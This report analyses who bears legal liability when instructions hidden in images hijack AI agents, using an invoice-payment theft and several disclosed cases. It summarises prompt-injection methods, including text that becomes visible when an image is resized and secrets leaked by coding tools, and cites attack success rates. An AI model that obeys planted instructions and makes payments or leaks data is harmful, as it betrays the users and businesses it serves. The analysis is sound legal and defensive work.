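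Good test results aren't necessarily a promise to the customer either. Anthropic's terms, together with the documents they incorporate, are the parties' entire agreement. The incorporated documents they name include the usage policy and the pricing page but not the system card. The 1.0% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 was therefore probably not a warranty. A customer that chose a model for its low rate would need the figure written into the contract before it could complain that the real rate was higher.

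Even then, the figure would be hard to enforce. If a supplier warrants that no more than 1% of hostile images will succeed, one theft doesn't prove a breach, because a 1% rate would still mean about one success in every hundred attempts. The customer would need enough recorded attacks to show that the true rate was higher, and few customers will have them. A warranty that the software blocks payments to accounts not on file is much more useful, because a single such payment proves a breach.

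A provider's disclosure of a model's weakness can hurt the software firm that sells an agent built on that model. The firm could read the provider's test results, but the manufacturer may not have known which model the agent used. If the firm knew of the weakness and still told customers that the agent was safe to run without approval, it can't blame the provider for that statement. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects customers to argue that they were fraudulently induced to sign by promises about functions an agent could not perform. It also expects them to allege gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, to get past a damages cap.

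A claim of gross negligence is stronger against a supplier that knew about a danger and did nothing than against one the attack surprised. But gross negligence is difficult to prove, and supplying a model that an attacker fools is well short of it when nobody can make such a model fully secure. The manufacturer would have a better case if the supplier had known that hidden text could redirect payments, had an easy way to block new accounts and had left it out to save money.

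A specific warning protects a supplier better than a general one. Anthropic, for example, warns users of Claude Code Security Review about prompt injection by name and tells them how to avoid it. The usual warning that outputs may be inaccurate is weaker, because a reader would take it to mean factual errors, not payments to thieves. It might still be enough to protect the supplier between businesses, especially where the contract also disclaims every warranty.

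### What customers can negotiate

Suppliers can agree to different terms. Anthropic, for example, has a version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers, who purchase through the reseller Carahsoft, and its standard terms allow signed amendments. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often a large customer gets a higher liability cap. A small manufacturer will have more success negotiating with a small software firm than with a model provider.

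According to Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?*, lawyers who reviewed several agent platforms found that few contracts dealt with risks specific to agents. Perrin (2026), in a guide for the law firm Kingsley Napley, writes that employees often start using AI tools before anyone has read the terms.

Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) makes the most useful proposal for the invoice case. It recommends attaching a schedule to the contract that lists what the agent may do, which systems it may access and when a person must approve an action. The advice is for suppliers, which could otherwise be responsible for anything their agents might foreseeably do, but a schedule would also help customers. If it allowed payments only to approved accounts and the agent paid someone else, the manufacturer could show that the agent had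 exceeded its limits without having to prove how the image caused the payment.

The supplier would also want the schedule to list the customer's duties. Mayer Brown suggests that it explain how a customer's changes to the tool affect the supplier's warranties. A manufacturer that later switches off approval could then lose part of its protection, so someone who understands the contract should make that decision.

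Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), written mainly for businesses that sell AI services under English law, advises suppliers not to promise that an AI system will be free of errors. It recommends warranties on matters they can control and check, such as agreed security measures, specified tests and procedures for human review. Customers can ask for these warranties too. For an agent that reads scans, the specified tests should include instructions hidden in images, since a supplier could otherwise meet the requirement by testing only typed attacks.

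Barnes Law also suggests naming the underlying model where a change could affect security. This would be useful because a replacement model may be much easier to fool. Mayer Brown expects customers to sue suppliers for bad faith over updates that make an agent worse, even where the contract doesn't mention updates. A clause requiring notice before the model changes would be simpler to enforce. But a firm that rents its model can promise only to pass on the notices it receives, unless the model's provider makes it a similar commitment.

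The contract should also specify which records each party must keep, including the images the model received, and for how long. Barnes Law lists prompts, outputs, model versions and human interventions as possible evidence.

Raising the liability cap is the most direct way to change who pays, but suppliers will resist it more than any other request. A supplier that earns $60,000 a year from a customer has good reason to refuse liability for every payment the customer makes. A higher cap for specific failures, such as a payment outside the agreed limits, is more realistic because the supplier can control that risk. The customer would accept the ordinary cap for other failures.

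A supplier also can't count on every exclusion it writes. Barnes Law warns that excluding all losses from AI output may give less protection than expected if the exclusion conflicts with the supplier's main obligations, and English law controls some exclusions between businesses. The customer may still have to go through an expensive dispute to find out whether a clause is valid.

### Fraud, computer attack or neither

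Insurance might cover some of the $340,000 that the manufacturer can't recover from the firm. Crime and cyber policies commonly distinguish computer fraud, in which a thief uses a computer to take money, from social engineering, in which a thief tricks an employee into sending it. The limit for social engineering is often much lower.

A hijacked payment agent doesn't fit either description well. Nobody broke into the manufacturer's systems, because the scan arrived by the usual route and the agent had permission to pay. The attacker deceived software, although an insurer could argue that the attacker also deceived the clerk who forwarded the scan.

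American courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers simpler thefts. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer's computer fraud insurance covered about $834,000 it had paid to a thief who posed as a supplier by email. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021), a company lost about $1 million in a similar theft but received only the $100,000 available under its social engineering cover. Its larger computer fraud cover applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and its employees had knowingly made these.

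Under wording like that in the second case, the victim of a hijacked agent might do better than a company whose employees were fooled, because no employee at the manufacturer knew about the $400,000 payment. The insurer would argue that the manufacturer had consented in advance by letting the agent pay without approval. If the insurer won and paid a $100,000 social engineering limit, the manufacturer would recover $160,000, or 40% of its loss, including the $60,000 from the firm. If the manufacturer won under a $1 million computer fraud limit, insurance could cover almost all of the loss.

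Some insurers have tried to remove this kind of doubt. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that extends its cover to security failures caused by AI and to fraudulent payment instructions sent with the help of AI. The wording is better suited to phone calls that use a faked voice than to images with hidden instructions for the victim's own AI agent, so a customer would still have to check how it applies to such images.

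Others have moved in the opposite direction. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These exclusions matter little for a stolen payment, since general liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and certain advertising claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion that also applies to professional liability policies. That could affect the manufacturer indirectly, because the software firm would use its professional liability policy to pay the manufacturer's claim.

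A manufacturer can therefore ask the firm for proof that the firm's insurance covers its agents' actions. It can also ask its own insurer to confirm in writing how it would treat a payment caused by a planted instruction. The manufacturer should tell its insurer that the agent pays without a person's approval, because an insurer that learns this only after a theft may argue that the manufacturer misdescribed its payment controls when it applied for the policy.

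## European law: security duties, reporting and product liability

Some legal duties apply regardless of contract terms. In the European Union, three laws matter most when instructions hidden in an image take control of an AI product. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models they run on. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware. Regulators enforce both, mainly through fines, which don't repay anyone who lost money. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software.

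None of the three laws mentions prompt injection, so lawyers have to work out how their general wording applies. Many of the duties are also new or not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The table lists the new dates, taken from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), alongside those of the other two laws.

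| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose model providers inform builders; providers of the most powerful models also secure them | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report actively exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive: compensate people harmed by defective products | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
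| AI Act: high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' other security duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Which AI systems must resist manipulation

The AI Act's most direct duty is in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and one applicant sends a scanned CV with faint text telling the model to rank them first. The employer invited the applicant to send a CV but not to direct the ranking, so the duty should cover this attack.

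Article 15 also lists attacks that developers must address where appropriate, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Altered pixels that make a model misread a picture are a standard example. A hidden instruction fits that wording less well, because a hijacked model may have read the text correctly and then followed it. This probably doesn't matter, since the list only gives examples and the general duty covers any altered output.

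Accidents fall under a different paragraph of the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate causes of changed outputs from natural ones, such as data that differ from a model's training data. If the model misreads a CV because of a coffee stain, the relevant duty is to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The security duty applies if someone planted text in the CV.

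Neither duty requires perfect security. Security measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, which the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* describes as an element of proportionality. A company could therefore comply even if some attacks succeed. But it would have trouble defending a product that reads scans if it had tested it only against typed attacks.

The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to most of the products in the disclosed attacks. The listed high-risk uses include recruitment, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure, but not paying invoices, browsing the web or writing code. Article 15 therefore probably doesn't cover the agent in the invoice case, however much money it can move. Diagnostic software like that imitated in the hospital experiments could be covered as a medical device, but only from August 2028.

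A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Legal 500 reports that this test applies to each type and model. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2028 that Article 15 doesn't cover because the vendor first sold that model in 2027.

The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one way an AI system in a regulated product can become high-risk. A function that serves only automation or convenience no longer counts as one. An assistant that reads scanned maintenance forms for a lift company would probably stay outside the high-risk rules unless its maker intended it to prevent danger.

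### Passing warnings down the chain

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definitions. In the invoice case, the software firm is the provider of the agent, another company is the provider of the model, and the manufacturer is the deployer.

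A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If the manufacturer started using its invoice agent to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk. Under Article 25, the manufacturer would take over the provider's duties, including the duty to make the system resistant to manipulation, which few manufacturers could do without help.

The software firm would have to provide some of that help. Under the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must supply technical documentation, give access for testing, and inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". A tendency to follow instructions in images is a known limitation. But the firm has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Any supplier can put that in its terms, so these duties may help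 few customers.

Another part of Article 25, which is harder to avoid, requires a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the seller needs to comply with the Act. The maker of a recruitment tool could use this requirement to ask its model provider for the success rates of image-based attacks. But the Act doesn't list such rates, so the maker would have to negotiate for them.

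Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how a small company would get a written agreement from the publisher of a model that anyone can download. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study of these rules, says that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The calendar theft through Gemini CLI, for example, depended on a configuration from Zapier, which had supplied neither the model nor the agent.

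Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26, including following the provider's instructions for use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists assigning competent people to oversee the system, ensuring data quality, monitoring the system's operation, and suspending it when a risk appears.

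The duty to follow instructions gives a supplier's warnings legal force. If the instructions for a recruitment tool require a person to compare every scanned CV with the model's summary, an employer that skips this step breaks the law. Suppliers may be tempted to write long lists of precautions that nobody can follow. A regulator should give such a list little weight if the supplier could have more easily prevented the problem by changing the product.

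Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. The logs may not include the scans, so an employer should keep the scans too.

### What model providers owe the builders

Article 53 already applies to the invoice case because it covers general-purpose models whether or not they are used in a high-risk system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) explains that the model provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If a model may obey text in a picture, the builder of a payment agent needs to know about that limitation.

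A provider could probably meet the Article 53 duty with a general warning, since the Act doesn't expressly require an attack success rate, let alone a separate one for images. The information goes to the software firm, and Article 53 doesn't require the firm to pass it on to the manufacturer. Many open-source models are exempt from the duty, so a vendor may get the least documentation for the kind of model most exposed to attacks that alter pixels.

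Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 55*.

The cybersecurity duty covers more than theft of the model. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lists leaks, unauthorised releases and "circumvention of safety measures". A hidden instruction that makes a model reveal passwords it was trained to protect circumvents a safety measure in the ordinary sense of the words.

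Two things weaken that reading. First, a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty of its own, and this one's examples, such as securing servers and controlling access, would not stop a model from following instructions hidden in an image. Second, the duty concerns systemic risks. A single stolen payment is hardly systemic, though an image that hijacked the same popular agent at thousands of companies might be.

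The testing duty is a firmer basis. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers of these models should conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, particularly before its first release. They should also cooperate with other companies in the supply chain. A provider that sells a model that reads images but never tests it with hostile ones has left out an obvious part of adversarial testing.

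A theft could also trigger the duty to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property, even if an AI system causes it indirectly. The manufacturer would argue that losing $400,000 qualifies. The model provider might answer that stolen money is a financial loss, not damage to property. The provider may never hear of the theft, because its customer is the software firm or the cloud service.

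The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also has sole responsibility for certain AI systems built on them. It can inspect companies and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

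The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU, whether or not they count as high-risk AI. This includes most AI browsers and coding tools. A free product is still covered if the company uses it to make money from other services.

The Act covers processing on a remote server if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the server software or had it developed under its responsibility. Other cloud services are outside the Act. A separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates the companies that run them, but generally only if those companies are medium-sized or larger.

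The table applies these rules to products from the disclosed attacks and to two versions of the invoice agent. The entries marked "probably" are interpretations.

| Product | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Comet and other AI browsers | Covered; browsers are "important products", which face stricter assessment |
| Gemini CLI | Program covered; Google's server processing probably covered too |
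| Cursor with its own Composer-2 model | Program covered; the model's server probably covered |
| Cursor with a rented Claude model | Program covered; the model probably an outside service |
| Gemini's web interface used on its own | Probably outside |
| Invoice agent installed on the manufacturer's computers | Covered |
| Invoice agent used only through a website | Probably outside |

The same coding tool can therefore contain a regulated model or an unregulated one, depending on which the developer selects from a menu. In the Ghostcommit tests, Cursor exposed secrets with both kinds. Cursor's maker would be responsible for the security of its program in either case, and manufacturers must take care that components from other companies don't compromise their products. It is debatable whether a model rented over the internet counts as a component.

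The division makes little sense to the manufacturer in the invoice case, because hidden text does the same damage whether the agent runs on the manufacturer's computers or the software firm's. If the firm is small and sells access through a website, it may fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a product covered by the first is also a high-risk AI system. The product is treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Its accuracy and resistance to ordinary errors must still be assessed separately.

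### A weakness that nobody can fix

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A product that follows instructions in a stranger's picture has such a susceptibility. The definition doesn't require a CVE, a coding mistake or an available fix, so prompt injection still meets it even if a company calls it a known limitation of the technology.

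From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Every leading model is known to be susceptible to prompt injection. Read literally, the requirement would make it illegal to sell an AI browser or a coding agent in the EU from that date.

The Act applies this requirement on the basis of a risk assessment and "where applicable". A manufacturer that considers a requirement inapplicable must justify this in its technical documentation. A browser maker could write that no company can remove the weakness, but that justification would excuse reckless products as readily as careful ones.

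The better answer depends on whether the vulnerability is "exploitable", meaning that an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The Act covers the whole product, not the model alone. If the invoice agent can pay only accounts already on file, a thief can do little with the model's susceptibility. The same weakness is exploitable in an agent with unrestricted access to a bank account.

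On this reading, vendors have to limit what a fooled model can reach, but they don't have to build a model that nobody can fool. This matches the advice of David C and Trail of Bits. Some cases remain hard. A browser assistant, for example, has to open websites to be useful, and each one is a possible route for stolen data. No court could have ruled on this reading yet, because the requirement doesn't apply yet.

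Several other requirements support this interpretation. From December 2027, products must protect commands and data against manipulation the user hasn't authorised, limit their attack surfaces, reduce the impact of incidents and record relevant internal activity. They must also have a secure default configuration. A business customer can agree to a different default only for a tailor-made product. The software firm would therefore struggle to justify selling the manufacturer a standard agent with payment approval switched off by default.

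Manufacturers must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This would make a warning about hostile images a legal requirement for many products. For Gemini CLI, the warning should arguably include the fact that resizing an image can reveal text the user has never seen.

The Act requires a manufacturer to publicly describe a vulnerability, its severity and the versions affected only once a security update is available. A company that decides not to fix a weakness therefore has no duty to publish it under this rule, although it must still warn users of significant risks and address vulnerabilities in proportion to the danger. In the Comment and Control case, Anthropic changed a tool without issuing an advisory. The rule would have applied to that change if the Act's full requirements had been in force and covered the tool.

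### Twenty-four hours to report

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to covered products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must notify a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any measures that users can take
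- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available

It must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. These notices could reach customers such as the manufacturer in the invoice case, who currently depend on the software firm to pass on warnings.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The demonstrations by Trail of Bits, Brave and the Ghostcommit researchers don't meet that test, because the researchers attacked their own set-ups. If the duty had been in force in 2025, Google and Perplexity would not have had to report those findings under it.

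The theft in the invoice case would meet the test if the agent was a covered product and the software firm had reliable evidence of the cause. The evidence may be the hardest part, because if nobody kept the scan, the firm might see only a payment to the wrong account and treat it as an ordinary error. The Act doesn't set a deadline for discovering the cause, so the 24 hours may never begin for a company with poor records.

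It is also unclear how often a manufacturer has to report a weakness that never goes away. If criminals use ten differently worded images against the same agent, these could be ten uses of one vulnerability, which the company reported after the first attack, or several vulnerabilities that need different fixes. Treating them all as one would limit paperwork but could hide a new method that gets past existing defences. A sensible company would report again when users need to do something different to protect themselves.

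Manufacturers must separately report severe incidents affecting the security of a product. That duty seems aimed mainly at break-ins at the manufacturer, such as an attacker tampering with its software updates, so it is less likely to cover a malicious invoice sent to a customer. Regulators can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline under either duty.

### When AI software counts as defective

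The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

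The new law explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and so avoids the Cyber Resilience Act's division between programs and online services. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. The company that sells the finished product is liable, and the maker of a defective component may be too. A model provider could therefore share liability with the application vendor, and the victim could claim the full amount from either.

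A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use and the cybersecurity requirements that apply to its safety. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect unless the company rebuts it. A breach of the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help an injured person, even though those laws mainly provide for fines.

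A vendor could reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to expect an AI model alone to resist every attack. That argument is less convincing for a complete product that gives the model dangerous powers without limiting them. A warning in the manual may not help the vendor, because according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive keeps a defence for a company that can show that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it marketed the product or while it still controlled it. A typical example is a drug with a side effect that no existing test could reveal.

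This defence is a poor fit for prompt injection, because it excuses companies for dangers they couldn't discover, not for known dangers they couldn't eliminate. Companies themselves publish tests of how often prompt injection succeeds. The defect is the product's known tendency to obey instructions hidden in images, so it wouldn't help a vendor to argue that nobody had seen the particular image that caused the harm.

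Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 1995, under the old law, after a reusable mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a child. The industry knew such bottles could have fine cracks, so the maker could not rely on the defence merely because nobody could have found the crack in that bottle. A hidden instruction is similar, because reviewers may be unable to find it in a given image, but everyone in the business knows such images exist.

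An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim. The directive applies this rule to any third party who contributes to the damage, and its preamble mentions someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The company may try to recover the money from the attacker if the attacker can be found. A victim's own carelessness, however, can reduce or eliminate compensation. If a consumer had ignored a clear warning and switched off a confirmation step, the company would certainly argue that this was careless, but the argument would be weak if the supplier's instructions had told the consumer to switch it off.

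Companies can't exclude or limit this liability in a contract with the injured person. The caps and disclaimers that protect suppliers from business customers would therefore have no effect on a valid claim.

### Who can claim, and for what

The manufacturer in the invoice case probably can't claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Stolen money is a purely financial loss, so it is not covered.

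The second limit affects consumers too. The table assumes that each victim could prove that a hidden instruction exploited a defect in the product.

| What happened | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| The invoice agent sends the manufacturer's $400,000 to a thief | No; a company suffered a financial loss |
| A personal shopping agent sends a consumer's savings to a thief | Probably not; the loss is purely financial |
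| Diagnostic software reports a tumour as healthy tissue, and the delay injures the patient | Yes |
| An assistant obeys a picture and deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| A browser sends a consumer's private emails to a stranger | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm |

The patient has the strongest case. Clusmann and colleagues showed that text in a medical image could make models miss tumours, so a company selling diagnostic software could not claim the danger was undiscoverable. The patient would still have to show that the missed tumour made the illness worse and that the model's answer affected the treatment. The claim might fail if a doctor had examined the same scan and would have reached the same conclusion without the software.

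A patient with no access to the hospital's systems or the model would find it difficult to prove a claim. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and courts can presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

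Victims the directive doesn't cover may have other claims. The EU's data protection law can provide compensation for a leak of personal information, and the manufacturer can sue under its contract or national law. But the directive doesn't let the business in the invoice case bypass its contract, and none of these three EU laws guarantees that it will get its money back.

The old law still governs products marketed on or before 9 December 2026, and lawyers have long disagreed about how far it covers software. AI products change constantly, so companies and victims may argue about whether a large update created a new product. If a vendor replaced its agent's model in 2027, the new rules could apply even though customers had been using the agent for years.

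Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* page. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, apply directly. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a consumer generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Countries also have some freedom to withhold the defence for undiscoverable defects from certain products, so outcomes could differ from one country to another.

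### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

The Munich I Regional Court has held Google directly responsible for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* dates the ruling to 28 May 2026. The summaries had described a publishing house and its subsidiary as known for dubious business practices. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the system had confused them with other companies.

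The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves and treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google says the summaries are designed to reflect information already on the web, and in June it was preparing to appeal.

The rejected argument resembles the terms that make customers responsible for evaluating an AI product's output. The argument is even weaker when an image contains text that a person can't see. If a stranger hid instructions in a web image that made Google's summary defame a company, the Munich reasoning would apply fairly directly, because Google would still have written and published the summary.

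The comparison with the invoice case is much looser. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, calls the ruling a preliminary decision. According to her summary, quoted in PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, one of the court's reasons was that Google alone controlled the technology. The model provider, the software firm and the manufacturer share control of the invoice agent. The publishers were also outsiders who had agreed to nothing, whereas the manufacturer bought the agent, accepted the contract and chose to let the agent make payments without approval.

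The harm was also different, since the publishers objected to false statements about them and no attacker was involved. A court that holds a company responsible for what it publishes hasn't decided who should pay when a thief exploits a tool that several companies built and configured.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) uses the case to argue more broadly that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, businesses would replace employees with AI partly to escape responsibility for mistakes. That is a good reason to make a company answer to outsiders for its agent's conduct. In the invoice case, though, the principle would place responsibility first on the manufacturer, which deployed the agent and is also the victim. It doesn't settle how much the manufacturer should be able to recover from the companies that supplied the agent.

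## North American law: negligence, product liability and proposed rules for agents

American law is already close to the rule Schneier wants, because it generally treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on acting for others, classifies a computer program as an instrument of its user. Nearly every state also has a statute under which software can bind a business to a contract that no person reviewed. If the hijacked agent in the invoice case had ordered $400,000 of steel from an honest dealer, the manufacturer might well have had to pay for it.

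The manufacturer would have more trouble recovering its loss from the companies that supplied the agent. No federal statute covers liability for AI agents, so the manufacturer would have to rely mainly on state law. Apart from a contract claim, its main options would be to argue that a supplier was negligent or sold a defective product.

### What a negligence claim requires

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports on an October discussion in Washington. The element that is hardest to prove differs for each defendant.

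| Defendant | What the injured party would say it should have done | Hardest part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model to resist text in images, and warned builders about the weakness | Showing that it owed a duty to a stranger, and that better training would have stopped this image |
| Application vendor | Blocked payments to new accounts, and left approval on by default | Getting past a contract that already divides the losses |
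| Deployer, if an outsider such as a supplier sues | Limited the agent's access, and followed the vendor's warnings | Showing that an ordinary business should have expected hidden text |

American judges often explain reasonable precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If telephoning every supplier that changes its bank details takes two and a half hours a month at $40 an hour, the calls cost $1,200 a year. If they would prevent a $400,000 theft, skipping them is careless once the chance of that theft exceeds 0.3% a year. Approving all 300 monthly payments takes ten hours a month and costs $4,800 a year, so the chance would have to exceed 1.2% a year for skipping the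 approvals to be careless.

Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody knows the probability of a theft through an image. But the formula explains why a court would more readily expect a cheap, targeted check than human review of every payment. The same reasoning counts against the manufacturer, which could have made the calls itself.

A supplier can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors sell agents with the same weakness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also warns that care that is reasonable for AI agents today may look negligent once industry standards are established, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

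### The thief's part in the loss

American courts generally reject a supplier's obvious defense, that the thief caused the loss, when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the crimes did not relieve the employer of its duty to protect the data.

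The crime still has to be foreseeable. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that breaches by AI agents become easier to call foreseeable as they become more common. Whether prompt injection is foreseeable depends less on how common breaches are, because model providers publish tests of how often it succeeds. But a small deployer that has never read a system card can more plausibly argue that it didn't expect the attack.

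The injured party must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the loss, and "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. If every attack that gets past the precaution would also have worked without it, the chance is:

1 − (success rate with the precaution ÷ success rate without it)

In tests by Chen and colleagues, a standing rule against obeying instructions in pictures cut the attack success rate from 85% to 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 46% on GPT-5.5. If the software firm left that rule out of its agent and an attack succeeded, the chance that the rule would have prevented the attack is about 79% for an agent built on Gemini and about 2% for one built on GPT-5.5. The same omission could therefore make the firm liable with one model and not with the other.

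Choosing a weaker model is a borderline case. On the same assumption, an attack that fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro had about a 45% chance of failing on GPT-5.5, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. A court wouldn't decide on laboratory rates alone, but an expert witness would probably start with them. The manufacturer would have a stronger complaint that the firm had no fixed block on new accounts, which would have stopped the payment whatever the model did.

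A court would then consider the manufacturer's own carelessness in switching off approval. If the manufacturer were found 40% to blame, it could recover at most $240,000 of its $400,000. At 60%, it could recover $160,000 in California or New York but nothing in most states, which bar a claimant who is mostly to blame. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally bar a claimant who is to blame at all.

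### The economic loss rule

The manufacturer may never need these calculations, because the economic loss rule generally bars negligence and product liability claims for financial losses that don't come from personal injury or property damage. Courts want businesses to settle such losses in their contracts. They also worry that one careless act could otherwise make a company liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

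Because the manufacturer lost only money, tort law probably doesn't offer it a way around the $60,000 cap. If it sued the software firm for negligence, the firm would argue that their contract, and therefore the cap, governs the loss. If it sued the model provider, with which it has no contract, the provider would argue that it had no duty to protect a stranger from financial loss.

*Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018) shows how a court may treat a chain of companies. Hackers stole card numbers from a supermarket chain, and banks sued it for the cost of replacing cards and refunding customers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the banks and the supermarket had all joined card networks whose contracts already allocated such losses. A model provider could similarly argue that its contract with the software firm, and the firm's contract with the manufacturer,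 already allocate the losses from a prompt injection attack.

The rule varies between states and has exceptions. In the UPMC case, Pennsylvania's court let the employees claim purely financial losses because the employer's duty didn't arise from a contract. But the employees had to hand over their data to get a job, while the manufacturer chose the agent and could at least try to negotiate. The exception for fraud is more promising if the firm knowingly gave the manufacturer false assurances about the agent's safety.

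The manufacturer's bank is unlikely to cover the remaining loss. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted with small variations, a business customer generally bears the loss if the payment order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer and the bank had agreed on. The agent in the invoice case used the manufacturer's credentials, so the bank would have received a valid order.

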